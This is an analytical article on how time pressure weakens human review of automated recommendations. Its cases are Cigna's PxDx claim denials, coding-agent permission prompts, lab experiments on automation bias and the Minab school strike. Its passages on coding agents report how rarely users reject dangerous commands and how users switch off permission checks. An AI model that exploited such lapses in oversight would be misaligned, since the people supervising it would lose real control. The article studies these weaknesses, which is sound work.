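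Cigna also measured its doctors' speed. Each month they received a scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared, according to ProPublica. Rucker and Armstrong's follow-up, *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, reported that the company tracked every minute its doctors spent deciding on claims. The doctor, Debby Day, said speed counted towards raises and bonuses, according to a summary in Managed Healthcare Executive's *What We're Reading*. Cigna called her a disgruntled former employee and said it did not use the scores to track individual doctors.

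Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in 2023. Cigna's health plans require a medical director to decide what is medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had followed them because its doctors use PxDx. Judge Dale Drozd rejected that reading on 31 March 2025, writing that it would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He allowed some plaintiffs to pursue claims of breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition, and dismissed others. He was ruling on whether the case could go ahead, not on whether Cigna had broken the law. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether some services are medically necessary, but denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

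The existing schedule sets the case for trial on 30 November 2027. Two named plaintiffs remain after a third left in August 2026. Later that month both sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which proposed a deadline of 29 October for the plaintiffs to ask the court to let them represent a wider class of patients, and a March 2027 deadline for the last brief on that question. A similar case over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

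### Approving a coding agent's commands

Software developers face a similar flow of requests. Many coding agents, which are AI programs that write and run code, ask the user's permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of these requests. It gives no review times, and most of the commands are probably safe.

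Anthropic tested whether users would catch a bad command by having 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous one. The testers rejected 13.6 per cent of the dangerous requests. The rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and they weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than developers working on their own.

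Users also change the settings so that the agent asks for permission less often, much as Hill and Gerras predict, except that here the product allows it. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission requests. Almost half of active command-line users have written rules that approve certain commands in advance, and most of those users' rules are broad enough to allow nearly any command.

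In August 2026 Anthropic began to turn on by default an automated check that approves safe actions and blocks risky ones. The check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the test. Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

The same data contain some evidence for keeping human review. Users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans for a whole piece of work, compared with 3 per cent of single commands. Many of those rejections may be about taste rather than danger, but people evidently do object when asked about something they care about. Hill and Gerras warn that bundling small decisions into a larger one makes people less aware of what they are approving, but a plan that people can read and understand may get more attention than 50 separate commands.

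### What a short average doesn't prove

An average review time can hide long reviews of the cases that need them. Suppose a reviewer spends five seconds on each of 95 easy cases and ten minutes on each of five hard ones. The average is about 35 seconds, the same as for someone who spends 35 seconds on every case. To tell the two reviewers apart, an organisation would have to look at how the times are distributed and whether the long reviews were of the hard cases.

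Batching can also be reasonable when cases are alike. If a cosmetic procedure is never covered for a certain diagnosis, a doctor learns nothing new from the fiftieth identical claim. The important judgement was made earlier, when someone decided which diagnoses belonged on the list, and the 1.2 seconds doesn't include that work. But a batch can contain exceptions. Cigna refused to pay for one patient's vitamin D test even though it had confirmed a deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer who had read his medical record ruled that it had been necessary. A Cigna doctor could not have seen this by spending longer on the same codes, because the relevant facts were in the patient's file.

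Other checks may take place before the timed review. The officer who described spending 20 seconds on a target said he spent that time "at this stage", and the IDF's rules call for separate assessments. Ynet reports that the army approved wide use of Lavender only after intelligence staff checked a random sample of its results and put its accuracy at 90 per cent. Such a sample can show that about one in ten people on a list doesn't belong there, but someone has to check each person to find out which ones.

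## How review time affects the errors people catch

People who decide faster usually make more mistakes, a pattern that psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. But reviewers don't always catch more errors when they have more time. A doctor who has never heard of a disease may be no more likely to recognise it in ten minutes than in one. Two simple models help show when extra time is likely to matter.

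### Deciding on less evidence

The psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced the drift-diffusion model in 1978 to explain how long people take to answer in memory tests. In this model, a reviewer checking a recommendation would start midway between two bounds, "accept" and "reject". Each piece of evidence moves the reviewer towards one of them, with some random noise, until the reviewer reaches a bound and decides.

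error = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(2av ÷ s²))

mean time = (a ÷ v) × tanh(av ÷ s²)

The error is the probability of a wrong decision, and the mean time is the average time taken to reach a bound. The distance from the starting point to each bound is *a*, which represents how much evidence the reviewer wants before deciding. The drift rate *v* is the average speed at which evidence builds towards the right answer, so it is high for easy cases and knowledgeable reviewers. The amount of random noise is *s*. The function exp raises e (about 2.718) to a power, and tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, rises from 0 and levels off at 1.

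The table sets *v* and *s* to 1 and changes only the bound. The units of time are arbitrary.

| Bound (a) | Mean time | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 27% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 12% |
| 2 | 1.93 | 2% |

The bound is the amount of evidence needed to reach a decision. Halving it from 1 to 0.5 cuts the time by 70 per cent and more than doubles the errors. A manager who tells reviewers to hurry has roughly the same effect, because the reviewers have to settle for less evidence.

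A clearer display or better training raises *v* instead. If *v* doubles while the bound stays at 1, the mean time falls to 0.48 and errors fall to 2 per cent. Review time can therefore drop because reviewers have become better at the job or because they have become less careful, and a log of times doesn't show which.

### A head start for "accept"

The model can represent automation bias as a starting point nearer to "accept". A reviewer who expects the machine to be right needs less evidence to agree with it and more to reject its advice. The next table uses an invented head start of 0.25 towards "accept" and keeps *v* and *s* at 1.

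| Bound (a) | Head start | Wrong recommendations accepted | Right recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 12% | 12% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 21% | 6% |
| 0.5 | None | 27% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 54% | 10% |

The same head start does more harm when the reviewer is in a hurry, because it covers half the distance to "accept" when the bound is 0.5 but only a quarter when the bound is 1. The hurried, biased reviewer in the last row accepts more than half of the wrong recommendations.

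Some head start can still be sensible. If 950 of 1,000 recommendations are right, a head start reduces the unhurried reviewer's mistakes from about 119 to 72, because the reviewer rejects far fewer right recommendations. But the reviewer also accepts 10 wrong recommendations instead of 6. Whether the head start is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to accept a wrong recommendation than to reject a right one.

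A machine's suggestion can influence people much more than in this example. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a category they believed an AI had chosen. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80 to 20 per cent.

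### Searching for an error

The drift-diffusion model suits a reviewer who is weighing evidence already in view. Often the reviewer first has to find the problem, such as a faint shadow on a scan or an old date in a file. A simple search model describes this:

detection rate = q × (1 − exp(−t ÷ τ))

Here *t* is the review time and *q* is the share of errors visible in the material shown to the reviewer. The time constant τ (tau) is the number of seconds the reviewer takes to find 63 per cent of the visible errors, so a larger τ means a slower search.

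Suppose 20 of the 1,000 recommendations made in an hour are wrong, *q* is 0.9 and τ is 60 seconds. These values are invented.

| Review time | Detection rate | Errors missed, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 26% | 15 |
| 72 seconds | 63% | 7 |
| 3 minutes | 86% | 3 |
| 5 minutes | 89% | 2 |
| 10 minutes | 90% | 2 |

Reviewers catch many errors in the first minute or so and almost none in the last five minutes. If 20 reviewers handle 1,000 decisions an hour, they can spend at most 72 seconds on each, and they miss about 7 errors. With 20 seconds on each, they miss about 15. Some errors are much easier to spot than others, so detection would probably rise faster at first than the formula implies, then keep rising slowly for longer.

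More review time cannot raise the detection rate above *q*. If the screen shows the evidence for only half of the errors, a reviewer with five minutes catches 50 per cent of them, fewer than a reviewer with 72 seconds and a more complete file. For an error like Cigna's denial of the vitamin D claim, *q* is zero until someone opens the patient's file.

### Wrong advice against the clock

Two online experiments in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) provide the most direct test of how time pressure affects reliance on AI. Volunteers played doctors to sick aliens and used a set of logical rules to choose a medicine for each. All the information they needed was on the screen. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine about 60 per cent of the time, a second-best one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent.

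In the second experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with or without timers on the screen. One timer counted down from 60 seconds for each alien, but people could continue after it reached zero. Among those who saw the recommendation together with the puzzle, the timers cut the average time from 76 seconds to 41. The share of second-best or wrong recommendations they followed rose from 41 to 59 per cent.

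Their overall accuracy, counting a second-best medicine as half right, fell only from 77 to 74 per cent. Most of the AI's recommendations were good, so following them more often barely lowered the average. A manager who saw only speed and overall accuracy would have judged the timers a success, even though the share of the AI's poor recommendations that people caught fell from 59 to 41 per cent. The AI also helped a lot under time pressure, when people without it scored only 51 per cent.

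Other volunteers had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's. They followed 44 per cent of its poor recommendations with timers and 36 per cent without. They took 55 seconds per alien, so the better protection took 14 seconds longer. Swaroop and colleagues found some evidence that this order suits certain people more than others. Under time pressure, the half of participants who relied most on the AI scored 55 per cent on hard puzzles when they saw its advice first and 70 per cent when they saw it second. The other half did about equally well either way.

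The results of the first experiment were less clear. Its 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. They followed 56 per cent of the poor recommendations with timers and 51 per cent without, a difference that could be due to chance. People who had worked with the timer kept up their speed after it disappeared, which made the two conditions harder to compare. If reviewers at work do the same, they could keep rushing after a busy week ends.

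Other early studies found that pressure sometimes made people rely on AI less. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and colleagues in which people who had already answered usually moved less towards the AI's advice when they had less time to reconsider. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) tested bonuses, penalties and a bonus with a time limit, and found that pressure could make people better or worse at judging when to follow the AI. People in a hurry can save time by either following advice or ignoring it, and their choice probably depends on whether they already have an answer when the advice arrives.

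### Newer experiments with mixed results

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 28 specialist staff, including pathologists. More than half had over 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with estimates from a working AI model. A ten-second countdown ran for half of the images in each round.

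The researchers counted how often experts first put an image on the correct side of a 25 per cent threshold, which matters for DNA sequencing, then switched to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without, or about 7 per cent each time. Each 280 includes assessments where the AI was right, so the 7 per cent can't be compared with a detection rate.

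The mistakes were larger under the countdown, averaging 28 percentage points from the true value instead of 19. With only 19 mistakes in each group, this difference could be due to chance. The evidence is firmer that the experts relied more on the AI when they were short of time. On a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it completely), their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Even so, they were more accurate with the AI and the countdown than they had been alone without a countdown, although by then they were seeing the images for the second time.

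In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 people whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants answered, saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system that was right 92.3 per cent of the time, and then answered again. They changed their answers on 17.7 per cent of the pairs shown for two seconds and 14.8 per cent of those shown for ten. Some of the increase at two seconds was reasonable, because participants' first answers were less accurate when they had less time.

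When the system was wrong, its verdict reduced participants' accuracy by 44 per cent in the two-second condition and 31 per cent in the ten-second condition. The difference was not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors in each condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Participants who had called their first answer a guess switched to the system's wrong verdict 33 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for those who had been certain. If less viewing time makes reviewers guess more often, it should also make them easier to mislead.

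Hua and colleagues also found that, even with ten seconds, people who had the system's help got fewer than 80 per cent of the pairs right, while the system alone got 92.3 per cent right. Participants overruled many of its correct verdicts and missed many of its errors. A few more seconds are unlikely to make ordinary reviewers a useful check on a task like this one.

In the second experiment in Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), 485 people answered seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. They could consult a chatbot that the researchers had set up to give the wrong answer about half the time. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers 75 per cent of the time when they had no time limit and 72 per cent when they had 30 seconds. Time pressure hardly changed how often they were misled, perhaps because most weren't checking the answers even without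 a time limit.

The time limit reduced accuracy in general. On the one puzzle each person had to answer without the chatbot, the share of correct answers fell from 47 to 33 per cent. When the chatbot gave misleading advice, its frequent users got 20 per cent of the puzzles right with no time limit and 12 per cent with a 30-second limit. The researchers counted unanswered puzzles as wrong, so some of these people may have run out of time rather than been fooled.

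The experiments with pathologists and with faces support the claim that people rely on a machine more when time is short, but neither these nor the chatbot experiment clearly shows that people then accept more of its errors. The face-matching system made too few errors to test this. The chatbot made many, but the people who consulted it followed most of its wrong answers with or without a time limit.

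### Reading scans faster

An experiment published in 2015 tested radiologists on something closer to their normal work, without AI. Five radiologists each read 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their usual speed and 12 similar ones at twice that speed. They made major misses in 6 of 60 scans (10 per cent) at their usual speed and in 16 of 60 (27 per cent) at the faster speed. Four of the five did worse when they hurried.

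Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* summarises criticism from the specialists Muroff and Berlin, who accept small studies like the 2015 experiment as pilots but object to generalising from them to all radiologists. They also question the assumption that fast radiologists are careless. In the drift-diffusion model, a naturally fast reader may accumulate evidence more quickly (a high *v*), while a reader told to double their speed has to decide on less evidence (a lower *a*). The 2015 experiment tested the second case, which is the one a speed target creates.

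Evidence from records of ordinary work is mixed. In a comparison covered by AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?*, radiologists had spent 25.8 minutes on CT exams whose reports contained discrepancies and 25.0 minutes on those whose reports did not. The times for X-rays were also similar. The samples were small, with 27 CT exams and 30 X-rays. Such a comparison can also hide a benefit of extra time, because radiologists tend to spend longer on difficult scans, where errors are more likely.

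AuntMinnie's *Higher neuro reading volume leads to more diagnostic errors* reports that radiologists read 46.6 exams on average during shifts in which they made an error and 34.1 during shifts in which they made none. Part of that gap would exist even if workload had no effect on care, because a radiologist who reads more exams has more chances to make at least one mistake. To isolate the effect of workload, researchers would need to compare the error rate per exam on busy and quiet shifts.

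Extra time seems to bring small returns once a review is already long. *Computed tomographic colonography* analysed 4,862 CT scans of the bowel. Radiologists spent an average of 30.5 minutes on each scan where they found nothing wrong. Those who took about five minutes (16 per cent) longer detected only about 1 per cent more polyps. This fits the flat end of the search curve, but we can't infer from it how the same radiologists would perform with only five minutes in total.

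### When extra time does not help

The best-known evidence against slowing down comes from *The etiology of diagnostic errors* (Norman, Sherbino and colleagues, 2014), which tested the common idea that doctors make diagnostic errors by relying on fast intuition and could avoid them by thinking more slowly. The participants were 204 second-year residents (doctors in specialist training) at three Canadian medical schools, and each diagnosed 20 cases on a computer. The researchers told 96 of them to be as quick as possible without making mistakes, and the other 108 to be careful, thorough and reflective.

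The careful group took 89 seconds per case and the quick group took 69, but their accuracy was almost identical, at 45.0 and 44.5 per cent. In both groups, wrong diagnoses took an average of 17 seconds longer than right ones. Residents who had scored higher in their licensing exam tended to do better.

These results make sense if a lack of knowledge held the residents back. A doctor who knows the disease recognises it quickly, and one who doesn't gains little by spending longer on the case. The drift-diffusion model also reproduces the slow errors. With *a* and *s* at 1, reducing *v* from 1 to 0.25 raises the mean time from 0.76 to 0.98 and the error rate from 12 to 38 per cent. Hard cases take longer and are more often wrong, but the extra time doesn't cause the errors. If *v* is zero, the reviewer has a 50 per cent chance of being wrong however long they take.

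The quick group took part in Norman and colleagues' experiment in 2010 and the careful group in 2011, so the researchers did not assign people to the two instructions at random. The quick group had no deadline and could slow down whenever a case seemed to need it. The groups' times differed by only 20 seconds, and there was no machine recommendation to check. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that telling reviewers to be more careful will catch more errors, but little reason to think that an organisation can cut review time from 72 seconds to 20 without harm.

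Imposed time limits seem to matter more than instructions. *The PERFORM Study* tested residents in obstetrics and gynaecology, who were 73 per cent accurate without a time limit and 50 per cent accurate with one. The timed questions were also harder. Adjusting for this raised the timed score to 57 per cent, still well below the untimed score.

How people spend the extra time also matters. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) reports an experiment in which 393 people read documents of varying reliability and wrote an essay justifying a decision about a civic problem. They had either 10 or 30 minutes. Some could use a large language model from the start, some only in the last third, and some not at all.

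Given ten minutes, people who had the model from the start wrote better essays than those who began alone, but given 30 minutes, they wrote worse ones. The extra time greatly improved the essays of people who began alone and did very little for the other group's. People who had the model from the start also remembered less of the documents. Writing an essay is different from approving a recommendation, but the finding suggests that a longer review may catch few extra errors if the reviewer spends it reading the AI's reasoning before forming a view of the case.

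People can also catch more errors without more time if they have a reason to look. In another experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some of 450 participants for each correct answer and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. Those participants rejected 42 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent among those who got neither the money nor the feedback. Since the researchers introduced both at once, the experiment doesn't show which made the difference. Many reviewers at work are never told which of the recommendations they accepted were wrong.

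### Why rare errors are easy to miss

The share of errors that people catch also depends on how common the errors are. Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues demonstrated this prevalence effect in 2005 with a laboratory task that resembled searching luggage for weapons. When half of the images contained a target, people missed 7 per cent of the targets. They missed 16 per cent when one image in ten contained a target and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did, although the targets were no harder to see. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and become more willing to answer "nothing there".

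Some of those misses may have been slips of the hand. In 2007 Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found that in a similar task the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their previous answer. But Wolfe's group later found that the effect persisted with more realistic images, even when people could make corrections. An undo button would help reviewers who notice a mistake just after clicking, but not those who don't notice it.

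The effect matters for decision support because a better AI makes wrong recommendations rarer. The next table applies the 2005 miss rates to 1,000 recommendations. Reviewers of a real system would have different rates, so the numbers only illustrate the pattern.

| Wrong recommendations in 1,000 | Miss rate | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7% | 465 | 35 |
| 100 | 16% | 84 | 16 |
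| 10 | 30% | 7 | 3 |

Fewer errors get through as the AI improves, even though reviewers catch a smaller share of them. The prevalence effect alone is therefore not a reason to use a worse system. But catching each error takes much more review time. At 72 seconds per review, reviewers spend about 14 minutes for every error they catch when 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and nearly three hours when only 10 are. An organisation that wants to reduce decision latency will find it hard to justify those three hours.

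Reviewers may come to a similar conclusion themselves. In the drift-diffusion example with a bound of 1 and no head start, the reviewer is wrong 12 per cent of the time. If the AI is wrong less often than that, accepting everything unread would produce fewer mistakes in total. That may be the right choice for spelling suggestions, but it is a bad one where accepting a wrong recommendation could kill someone and rejecting a right one wastes a few minutes.

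Experience during a single session may have a similar effect. The paid testers of Anthropic's coding agent caught fewer dangerous requests late in a session, after they had presumably seen dozens of harmless ones. Tiredness could also explain the decline. Adding known mistakes, called seeded errors, to the real cases might help by making reviewers see errors more often.

The danger is greatest when a reliable AI suddenly gets worse, for example after a software update or when it receives unfamiliar data. Suppose wrong recommendations jump from 10 back to 100 per 1,000. Reviewers used to the lower rate would at first miss about 30 of the 100, compared with 16 for reviewers used to the higher rate.

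## How an old data error passed through a fast process: the Minab school strike

In most of the experiments on time pressure, people had the evidence they needed on the screen. A reviewer working only from an outdated record lacks that evidence. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US officials told reporters that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. The likely cause was old target data that still classified the school as part of a naval base.

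### From naval base to school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood less than 100 yards from a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show the two in one compound. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (11 March 2026) reports that a wall was built between them in 2015 and that the school gained separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016. A play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. An image from December 2025 appears to show people playing in the yard, according to a CNN investigation summarised by Yuan Yuan (2026) for China's Xinhua news agency.

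The US records of the site were out of date. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains the military's main target database, in which each site has a number and an agency responsible for updating its entry. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on Los Angeles Times reporting, says that an analyst noticed changes at the Minab site in 2019 and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the target database, so the information never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

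Old entries were common in US target data. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some were 10 or 20 years old. A former DIA analyst said in a Sky documentary that internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, and that analysts routinely warned their superiors about records nobody had reviewed for years. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) discusses his testimony. If the rule covered the Minab site and its entry was last correct in 2015, at least two checks should have been due before the war.

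Accounts differ on how old the evidence was. The Decoder cites a New York Times finding that the imagery was seven years old, while CNN's sources described information from a decade ago. Both could be right if the label was older than the imagery. An image from 2019 would have shown the wall, but someone would still have had to notice it and ask why it was there.

### The weeks before the war

A former senior defence official quoted in RSN's *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* said that once a site is in the database, the military may not review it again until it considers a strike. This saves work in peacetime, since most potential targets are never attacked. But when a war approaches, the military has thousands of postponed checks to do at once.

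The Washington Post reported that planners also added hundreds of locations to the US target list in the final weeks, though it is not clear whether the school was among them. CNN's sources said senior Pentagon officials were pressing junior officers for targets. With little time, staff first updated "high-tier" targets such as missile launchers and aircraft, which move and directly threaten US forces. Many lower-tier entries, including the Minab site, remained out of date.

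Both MIDB and MARS marked the information on Iranian targets as needing an update before use. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that these warnings appeared in the software staff use to prepare targets. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed the warnings, and two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason. These accounts are anonymous, and no official record is available to check them against.

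It made sense to check mobile targets first, because a missile launcher may have moved since the day before. But the ranking was based on danger to US forces, not the chance of hitting civilians. Buildings don't move, so commanders could often have left one off the first day's list while someone checked it. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command and directed the war, later told Congress that the school was on an active cruise missile base. If so, he had a reason to strike the base early, but he still needed to know what each building was.

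### The strike and the investigation

The provincial governor put the strike at around 10:45 a.m., about an hour after the bombing of Iran began. A father whose two sons died told the Washington Post that the first missile hit after he arrived to collect them at about 11:20.

The first day's average pace, more than 1,000 targets or about one every 86 seconds, doesn't show how long reviewers had for the school. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military leaders who said the base would have been a "deliberate target", chosen in advance. The opening-day pace mattered mainly because it required staff to prepare a long list of targets before the war.

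Estimates of the number killed range from at least 157 to 182. Airwars (2026) identified victims by name and counted at least 157 dead and 95 wounded at the school and an adjacent pharmacy. A US Senate letter (2026) cites reports of at least 175 dead, including about 120 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites UN and Iranian officials for a total of at least 168, so some of the disagreement may be over whether 168 counts all the dead or only the children.

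The Pentagon announced a formal investigation in March, led by a general from outside Central Command. Lawmakers say he submitted a first version of his report in April. On 19 May Cooper said the investigation was nearly finished (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026), but on 13 July a Pentagon official told Reuters that it was "ongoing" (Stewart and Ali, 2026). Common Dreams (2026) reported on 28 July that the Pentagon had still not released the results.

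By June the military had said only that the attack "correlated" with US strikes on the base, and had not formally admitted harming civilians. President Trump said that month, "I don't think it was us". Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike on Minab* (2026) cites officials involved in the investigation who said the military knew within hours that it was responsible. Press TV belongs to the Iranian state, which has an interest in that account.

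Whether the military tried hard enough to learn from the strike is also disputed. It normally assesses a notable strike in three stages. Staff finished the first two within a week, but as of early July nobody had ordered the third, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. In *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen quotes sources who called this unprecedented and said Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews. A US official told him that the formal investigation was meant to replace the third stage. Either way, restricting the findings made it harder for officers still choosing targets in Iran to avoid the same mistake.

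### Checks that could have caught the error

| Check | What it could have shown | Did it take place before the strike? |
|---|---|---|
| Refresh the imagery | People in the school yard | Apparently not in time to correct the entry |
| Compare old and new images | The wall and the separate entrances | Unknown |
| Search open sources | The school's website and a business listing | No public evidence of a search |
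| Vet the underlying intelligence | The age of the entry and gaps in the evidence | Unknown; this step was optional |
| Review the risk to civilians | Children at the site on a school day | Unknown; the Pentagon had ended its main programme |

Albergotti's sources said that human reviewers would have reviewed the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they noticed an anomaly, they would normally have asked for a detailed comparison of satellite images using computer vision. It is not known whether anyone requested one. This arrangement is weak because the check most likely to reveal a change happens only if somebody already suspects one.

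A search of public information could also have prompted someone to recheck the building's military label. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, and archived copies of its website exist. But an analyst would first have had to match the school's address to the target's coordinates.

The military also has an optional procedure called target vetting, which tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but that it is unclear whether it vetted them. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign.

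Fewer people were available to examine the risk to civilians. In 2022 the Pentagon launched a strategy for reducing civilian harm, which called for real-time mapping of where civilians were and deeper analysis before attacks. It ended the programme in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* reports that Secretary Pete Hegseth dramatically scaled back an office that Congress had created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the past year, but they were referring to US operations in general. To show that the cuts contributed to this strike, investigators would have to establish that the programme's staff would have examined this site using information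 other than the old entry.

The shortage of targeting staff began much earlier. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said the targeting profession had withered over two decades of counterterrorism and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work. He also said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. A person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that the volume of targets could have overwhelmed Central Command's analysts.

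### Why a longer look at the same record would not have helped

When a target record describes a school as a naval building, the error isn't visible in the record itself (*q* in the search model is zero), so a reviewer can't find it by studying the record for longer. The reviewer has to check another source, such as a new image, and a fast process leaves less opportunity to do that.

Suppose that checking a recent image of each target would reveal 90 per cent of such errors. Reviewers who check images for half of their targets would catch 45 per cent of the errors. If a tighter deadline reduces that to a tenth of their targets, they would catch 9 per cent, even if they review the original records as carefully as before.

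Extra approvals have the same limit. US targets go through legal review and usually need the approval of a three-star commander. If four reviewers each had an independent 90 per cent chance of catching an error, only one error in 10,000 would get past them all. But if all four rely on the same old record, all four will miss an error in it. If that record lists a school as a naval building, a lawyer can apply the law correctly and still conclude that the building is a lawful target.

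Following up the warnings in MIDB and MARS could have avoided this problem. Although the warnings couldn't show that the building was a school, they did show that the entry might be wrong, which was enough reason to look for newer evidence. If CNN's sources are right, speed caused harm at this step, when commanders decided that staff didn't need to follow up the warnings.

The follow-up need not have taken long. If one analyst needs ten minutes to compare an old image with a new one, checking 1,000 fixed sites takes 167 hours of work, or a little over eight hours for 20 analysts. The ten-minute figure is invented, and difficult sites would take much longer. But even several days' work could fit into the weeks of planning before a war if commanders allowed time for it.

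### Three explanations

Albergotti's sources blame people rather than AI. They say intelligence analysts missed changes in the satellite images, and either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Officials quoted in The New York Times' *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* also thought human error was more likely than a failure of new technology. Albergotti says AI might have prevented the strike by searching the internet or comparing images.

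This account explains well how the error entered the records and why it stayed there. The site had changed years before the US military added language models to the Maven Smart System, and the bad data in Syria show that the problem is even older. The account explains the final review less well. Albergotti wrote in March that reviewers with old information would have had little reason to doubt the target, but CNN reported in July that the databases had shown them warnings to update it. Blaming people also doesn't rule out speed as a cause, since the commanders who reportedly bypassed the warnings were in a hurry.

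Critics of AI targeting warn that people will approve too many machine-generated targets with too little thought. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a researcher at the think tank Chatham House, who warns that approval could become "a mere formality". Oliverio reported that witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. Minab doesn't show that AI chose the school, but it supports the general point that an approval is worth little if nobody has checked the evidence behind it.

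The evidence on AI's role in the strike is contradictory. The Washington Post's sources said that Maven suggested targets, supplied coordinates and ranked targets by importance while planners prepared for the war. But a former senior defence official told the paper he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list. Klare, citing Central Command's preliminary assessment, writes that the building was added to an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision, but he also calls AI's role in the strike unclear.

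Woodcock and Dorsey offer a third explanation on the international law blog Opinio Juris. They argue that AI amplified the effects of faulty intelligence that it did not necessarily create. Software can very quickly turn a large store of records, good and bad, into possible strikes, while people have less time to question each one. Steps that slow the process, which Woodcock and Dorsey call "friction", also give people time to verify and doubt.

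They connect this to the legal duty to "do everything feasible" to verify that a target is not civilian. What is feasible depends partly on the time available. They warn that if rapid targeting becomes normal, armed forces may start to treat a check as infeasible because it doesn't fit a schedule the forces set themselves.

The amplifier explanation fits the known sequence, but its evidence about Minab mostly concerns the old database and doesn't show that AI caused anyone to skip a check. Commanders could have put the same pressure on staff working from paper lists. But if CSIS is right that Maven helped the military strike ten times as many targets in a day as before, commanders without it would probably have asked for a shorter list, and analysts would have had more time for each entry. An old error and commanders' haste are enough to explain the strike without a mistake by AI, though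 it is still unknown whether AI made the haste worse.

The Pentagon probably holds evidence that would help to separate the three explanations.

| Evidence | If people and databases were the cause | If over-rapid AI targeting was the cause | If AI amplified an old fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the site reached the strike list | Planners took it from an old list | Maven proposed it or moved it up, and staff accepted this unchecked | Maven carried the old entry into a much larger strike plan |
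| Time and staff for each target | Much the same as before AI | Too little to check Maven's output | Too little to update old entries |
| Wrong targets in other strikes | As common with old records as before AI | More common among AI-proposed targets | More common with old records when AI increased the workload |

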